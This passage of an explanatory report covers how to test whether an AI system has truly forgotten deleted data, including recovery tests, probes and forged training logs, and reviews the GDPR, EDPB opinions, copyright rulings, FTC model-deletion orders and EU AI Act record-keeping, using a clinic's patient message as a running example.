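But the recovery rates may be too high. A model that never learned about the authors might also have a high "recovery" rate, and the comparison doesn't include one. Some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's main example, SimNPO's model gives the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City. The judge also counted some made-up answers as leaks. When one model invented occupations for an author's parents, the judge scored the reply 0.739, far above the threshold of 0.2. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on seven of ten replies.

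The test used only 40 questions and one model with 3 billion weights. Translating the plain questions into seven other languages produced leaks in just 2.95% of replies, although Gupta and colleagues measured these leaks differently.

Questions that take several steps of reasoning can also reveal remaining knowledge that direct questions miss. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared the two types of question on five unlearning methods and found higher recovery rates for multi-step questions in most of the models tested. The clinic could ask when the patient's dose changed, and also how long after her March message it changed.

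### Tests that teach the model the answer

A recovery test can wrongly indicate that a model still holds deleted knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that some tests add so much new information to the model that they teach it the answer again. They also found that results vary greatly between tasks and that many tests rely on misleading correlations. They conclude that existing tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. They recommend that testers add as little information as possible and account for the task used to measure the result.

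If a reviewer retrained the clinic's unlearned model on m2 and the model then gave 1 June, the date could have come from the retraining. Deeb and Roger's method avoids this problem only if the facts in T do not help a model infer those in V. A reviewer can check this by taking a model that never learned either group, retraining it on T, and confirming that its accuracy on V does not improve.

Another approach is to examine the model's activations. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) trains a simple predictor, called a probe, to read the next word from them. The probe learns only from retained data, so it cannot learn the forgotten text during the test. If it can still predict words in the forget set, the unlearned model is still computing information about them. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes get low accuracy on models unlearned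 with RMU, even though adversarial prompts can still get answers from those models.

The speed at which a model relearns deleted knowledge can also help show whether that knowledge was gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes reversible forgetting, where the model's internal patterns largely survive and its performance returns quickly, from irreversible forgetting, where those patterns change substantially. Scores based on the model's output look similar in both cases. Relearning speed needs a baseline, however, because a model may quickly learn a simple fact it never knew.

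*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing the unlearned model's internal patterns with those of a model retrained without the forget set. An operator who had the retrained model could use it instead of the unlearned one, so the comparison is most useful for checking an unlearning method on a small model before applying it to a large one.

### Why weights cannot prove that data was never used

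All these tests look for traces of deleted data, but finding none does not prove that the data was never used. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights alone can never prove this, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

The distilled toy model, for example, ended up with the same weights as its teacher, (1, 2), without training on A, so someone who has only the weights cannot tell whether A was in the training data.

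For larger models, the argument concerns single training steps. Each step moves the weights according to the average gradient of a small batch of examples. An operator could look for a batch without m2 that has almost the same average gradient as a batch with it. The operator could replace every batch that contained m2 like this, and so write a false training log that omits m2 but leads to nearly the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

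Forging also makes it too easy to meet a simple definition of unlearning, which requires only that training without m2 could have produced the model's weights. The clinic could forge a log for its existing model and claim success without changing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used, and that outsiders must be able to inspect that procedure.

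A log written after the request is therefore weak evidence, even if its steps roughly reproduce the model. The clinic could strengthen its case by giving an auditor fingerprints of the training files and log entries as it creates them, so that it couldn't substitute other batches later. An exact replay would be harder to forge than an approximate one, because the substitute batches would have to reproduce every rounding error.

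### A checklist for a reviewer

1. **Claim.** Write down whether the operator claims to have deleted a record, stopped an answer or made the information unrecoverable.
2. **Test detail.** Choose something that only the deleted source contained, and confirm from earlier logs that the system could give it before the deletion.
3. **Copies.** Get the list of everything in the closure, check how complete the links are, and search the indexes, caches, logs, free database pages and backups.
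4. **Control.** Put the same questions to a copy of the system that never received the source. If no such copy exists, estimate how easily someone could guess the answer.
5. **Questions.** Ask directly, in other words and in several steps. Use the system's normal search, then give the model the surviving records directly.
6. **Retrieval off.** Repeat the questions without the external memory. If the system answers correctly more often than the control, suspect the weights.
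7. **Scoring.** Save every reply in full, look for partial answers, and have a person check a sample of the scores.
8. **Sample size.** Report the number of attempts beside every zero.
9. **Unlearned models.** Test the version that people use, including any compressed one. Retrain it on some of the forgotten facts, ask about others, and do the same with a model that never learned them.
10. **Procedure.** Inspect the list of training data, the training log, the checkpoints and the code, and find out who could have changed these records and when.
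11. **Test materials.** Delete the copies, prompts and saved replies once the review no longer needs them, because they may contain the information that the operator was asked to erase.

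## What the law asks to be recorded, erased and shown

If the clinic is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) determines whether it has to erase m2 and what it must be able to show afterwards. The GDPR covers personal data, which *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), defines as any information about an identified or identifiable living person, so the summary s, the profile entry p and any cached answers about the patient are personal data too. The DPC is the regulator that leads EU supervision of many large technology companies, because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

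### Four duties and the record each one needs

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds. The right applies if the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. It also applies if the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies, or if the person objects and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The main exceptions cover data needed for a legal duty, freedom of expression, public health, legal claims, or research that erasure would seriously impair. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

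These grounds depend on why the clinic holds each record, which a derivation graph does not show. If the patient withdraws her consent to the assistant reading her messages, the clinic may have to erase m2 but keep m3, which it holds under a duty to document her treatment. The clinic therefore needs to record the purpose and legal basis of each source. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the legal basis and retention period need rechecking whenever a system infers, generates or remembers something, so the clinic should record them for s and p as well.

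Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. It does not prohibit keeping the old value, as long as the file shows that the value is wrong or out of date. Guidance from the UK regulator, which applies a similar law, gives the example of a misdiagnosis that stays in a patient's file because it explains her treatment. If a patient disputes a recorded dose, Article 18 lets her require the clinic to do nothing with the figure except store it while the clinic checks whether it is right.

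If the clinic corrects or erases the data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The clinic must also tell the patient who those recipients are if she asks.

Article 5(2) requires the organisation to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles, including accuracy and keeping data no longer than necessary. It prescribes no format and does not require a link for every memory. But if the DPC asks whether the clinic erased m2 and everything derived from it, the clinic has to supply the evidence.

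| Duty | What the clinic must do | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure (Article 17) | Erase the patient's data if a ground applies and no exception does | Purpose and legal basis of each source, and the closure of m2 |
| Correction (Article 16) | Make 10 mg the current dose and mark 20 mg as past | Supersession links, both dates and the evidence for the change |
| Telling recipients (Article 19) | Notify the pharmacy, the partner hospital and anyone else who received the data | A log of what it disclosed, to whom and when |
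| Demonstrating compliance (Article 5(2)) | Show a regulator what it did | The request, the decision and its reasons, the steps taken and the test results |

Provenance also matters for access requests. Under Article 15, a person who asks what data an organisation holds about them can also ask for any available information about the source of data that did not come from them. If a profile entry had no links to its sources, the clinic would have little to tell the patient.

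Article 11 relieves an organisation of several duties if it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, but those duties apply again if the person supplies enough information to be identified. A patient who sends the clinic a copy of m2 has probably supplied enough. Technology trade bodies have relied on Article 11 to argue that data in a model is not personal if the developer cannot tell whom it concerns, according to the December 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. That claim is broader than Article 11 supports.

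### Whether weights contain personal data

In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg published a discussion paper arguing that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, and the weights record statistical relations between tokens, not the text itself. The authority argued that these tokens do not identify a person the way an account number does. It also argued that extracting training data from a model usually takes more effort than the law considers anyone reasonably likely to make.

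On this view, the patient could demand erasure or correction of the assistant's inputs and outputs, but could not make any demand about the model. Training on her message without a legal basis would still break the law, but would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators sit together, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted that December at the DPC's request. It concluded that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case. A model is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant, taking account of all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

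- the probability that someone can extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- the probability that someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to

The developer has to document its case, including how it selected the training data, what it did to prevent identification and how the model withstood attacks. If the documents are inadequate, a regulator can find a breach of Article 5(2) even if it has not extracted any data from the model.

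The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. If the model still contains personal data, the earlier breach may make later use unlawful, and another organisation that adopts the model should check how the developer made it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use. Regulators can order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed data or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself.

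Hamburg's argument from tokens is weak, because a compressed file does not contain readable names either, yet it can still hold personal data. Whether someone can get the data back matters more. The distillation experiments of Borkar and colleagues showed that models can reproduce passages of their training text. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO sees growing evidence that people can extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords. But reproducing some texts does not mean that a model holds every text it trained on, so the EDPB's case-by-case test fits the evidence better than a general rule that models do or do not contain personal data.

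The test is difficult to apply in practice because a developer has to show that extraction is very unlikely, and failed attacks are only limited evidence of that. The test's result may also depend on who holds the model. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the person. The EDPB has since issued draft guidance on anonymisation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026).

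A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law provides that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

### Whether weights contain copies of works

Two courts considered a similar copyright question in November 2025 and reached different results. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society representing songwriters and music publishers sued because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they learned from the whole training set, and that users are responsible for the answers their prompts produce.

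The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, because they were too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence. It held that a copy can exist in weights as probabilities, because copyright law covers copies in any form, including those perceptible only with technical help. German law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The court held that this exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare for training, but not works that remain reproducible in the model. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the answers. The judgment was not final when issued, and OpenAI could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

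In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion in the High Court in London. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced. Its remaining argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy without containing its photographs, because making the model had involved copying them.

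The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain or have contained a copy of the work. On the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

The courts applied different laws to different facts, so the rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while the London court had no evidence of stored photographs. A developer who wants to rely on the *Getty* reasoning should therefore test whether its model can reproduce works from its training data, and keep the results. Neither ruling makes training data traceable. A rights holder can show that a model reproduces a lyric, but needs the developer's records to learn which file the lyric came from.

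### Filters and opt-outs

Regulators have so far mostly accepted measures that don't change models already trained. In April 2023 OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy, where the regulator had ordered it to stop processing users' data. The company offered a form people could use to object to training on their data and a way to have inaccurate information erased, but told the regulator that correcting errors was technically impossible at the time.

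The privacy group noyb challenged this approach a year later, when OpenAI would not correct a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could filter answers about the person but could not block the wrong date without blocking other information too. Such a filter suppresses the wrong date without correcting it, and may also hide accurate facts that the person wants people to find.

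Opt-outs became common after two disputes in 2024. Kelly and O'Shea describe how X, the social network, at first shared its European users' data for AI training by default and later added a setting to turn this off. The DPC took X to court that August, and X agreed not to train its Grok model on European posts it had collected between May and August. Meta paused its own training plans after complaints from noyb and discussions with the DPC. Both companies had relied on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent but gives people the right to object.

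LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train its models on European members' data. After the DPC's review, LinkedIn narrowed the data, added safeguards for minors and offered an opt-out (LexisNexis, 2025). The DPC did not formally approve the training. In the UK, the ICO (2026) says its work led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and stopped some processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations.

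An opt-out works best before training starts. To apply one, a developer has to find the person's examples and remove them from the dataset before the next run. If the person opts out after training starts, the developer needs its training log to tell whether the model has already trained on those examples.

### Keeping private messages out of training

Much of this supervision happens before products launch. The DPC's September 2026 report describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss planned products with DPC staff, who try to influence the design before any processing begins. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the DPC handled about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025.

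The strictest recent limit applies to AI agents that can read people's email and direct messages. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages their agents could read. The DPC told them this would not comply with the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation probably do not know that an agent is reading it and so cannot opt out. The companies committed not to do it.

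The statement covers training, not whether an agent may keep a message in its external memory. A company that does both needs to keep its training data separate from its agents' memory. If an agent reads an email and saves a summary as its own note, a later training run could include that note unless the note carries the email's origin label.

The DPC also told companies that they may not train on special category data, such as health data, unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several have committed not to use it. Developers who scrape the web can collect such data by accident. Jameson's *Mind the gap* explains that none of the GDPR's exceptions for this data fits model training neatly. In draft guidelines, the EDPB suggests that the GDPR's prohibition on processing such data may not apply to data collected incidentally if four conditions hold. The processing must resemble a search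 engine's, the collection must be unintentional, the developer must have had real difficulty knowing in advance that it would capture such data, and the developer must prevent the data from spreading. The clinic could not use this argument for m2, because it knows that its patients' messages concern their health.

### The UK commitments of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had chosen 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. The eleventh was xAI, which the ICO is formally investigating over its Grok chatbot.

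The ICO expects developers to have a lawful basis for training, explain what they do, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Most of the published examples involve changes to documents. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of development. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents.

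People can learn from such documents that a developer may have trained on their data, but not whether it trained on a particular message. The ICO acknowledged that current training practices create "technical challenges" for compliance with UK law and is raising the problem with the government. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) adds that the ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises.

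### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European regulators by requiring companies to destroy models. Everalbum ran a photo app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about this and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the facial data it extracted without consent, and any model or algorithm it developed "in whole or in part" using its customers' biometric data.

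The FTC used similar terms in later cases:

| Company | Year | What it had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| WW and Kurbo (weight-loss app) | 2022 | Algorithms derived from data that it had collected unlawfully from children |
| Rite Aid (pharmacy chain) | 2023 | Algorithms and other products developed from face-recognition images |
| Avast (security software) | 2024 | Products and algorithms that its subsidiary derived from browsing data |
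| Gravy Analytics (location data) | 2025 | Data products developed from historic location data |

Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. This goes further than the GDPR's similar duty to tell recipients about an erasure.

Under these orders, a company only has to establish which models it developed with the data, not what the weights contain. It does not have to show that one photograph affected a model, and it cannot keep the model by showing that the effect was small. Compliance is therefore easier to check than a claim of unlearning, but a company with poor records may have to delete more models than the order requires because it cannot show which ones were free of the data.

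Whether an order covers copies of a model depends on its wording. An order like Everalbum's would cover the clinic's records model and presumably the booking model, which started from the same weights. It is less clear whether the clinic "used" patient messages to develop the phone model, which was trained only on the records model's answers.

The orders settle particular cases and bind only the companies involved, so they do not give consumers a general right to have a model deleted. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement with authors required less deletion than these orders did. The company agreed to destroy pirated book files it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy any models. The judge had already ruled that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

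### Training summaries and logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records even if no one has complained. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most developers must also keep technical documentation that covers the type and provenance of their training data.

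The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Lena argues that access to documents is not enough, because developers do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The same gap would affect a claim that a model has forgotten something, since a developer can choose an easy test and report that the model passed.

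The public summary is too coarse to show whether a developer trained on a particular text. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the web domains they scraped the most content from, and state whether they used data from their own users or text written by other models. A songwriter could learn that the developer scraped a lyrics site, but not whether it used a particular song. Nor could a patient find out whether m2 was in the training data.

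Under separate rules, high-risk AI systems must record events automatically while they run, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only keeps notes may not count as high-risk, but one that recommends doses might count as a medical device. The required logs are for monitoring the system and identifying risks, so a provider could comply without storing the full prompt that an auditor needs to trace an answer.

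### When the clinic has to keep what the patient wants erased

Other laws can require the clinic to keep the message. In Germany, doctors must keep treatment records for ten years after the treatment ends. They may change an entry only if the original content and the date of the change remain visible, so overwriting the 20 mg dose in a treatment record would break the law. If m2 is part of that record, the clinic can refuse to erase it there, because Article 17 makes an exception for duties under EU or national law.

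The exception covers only what the duty requires. The clinic may have to keep m2 in the medical file but still have to remove it from the assistant's memory, the search index and any future training set. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, so the clinic cannot treat it as permission to keep every message.

Courts can also order an organisation to keep data that it would normally delete. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had asked it to delete. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The GDPR's exception for legal duties does not cover such a US order, because it applies only to duties under EU law or the law of EU member states. The exception for legal claims might apply.

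An operator can keep the assistant from using a preserved record by encrypting it and restricting who has the key, but destroying the key would defeat the order. The clinic should label each record it keeps with the reason for keeping it, the law or order behind that reason and the expected end date. When the reason no longer applies, the clinic has to erase the record even if the patient does not ask again, because the GDPR does not allow it to keep personal data longer than the purpose requires.
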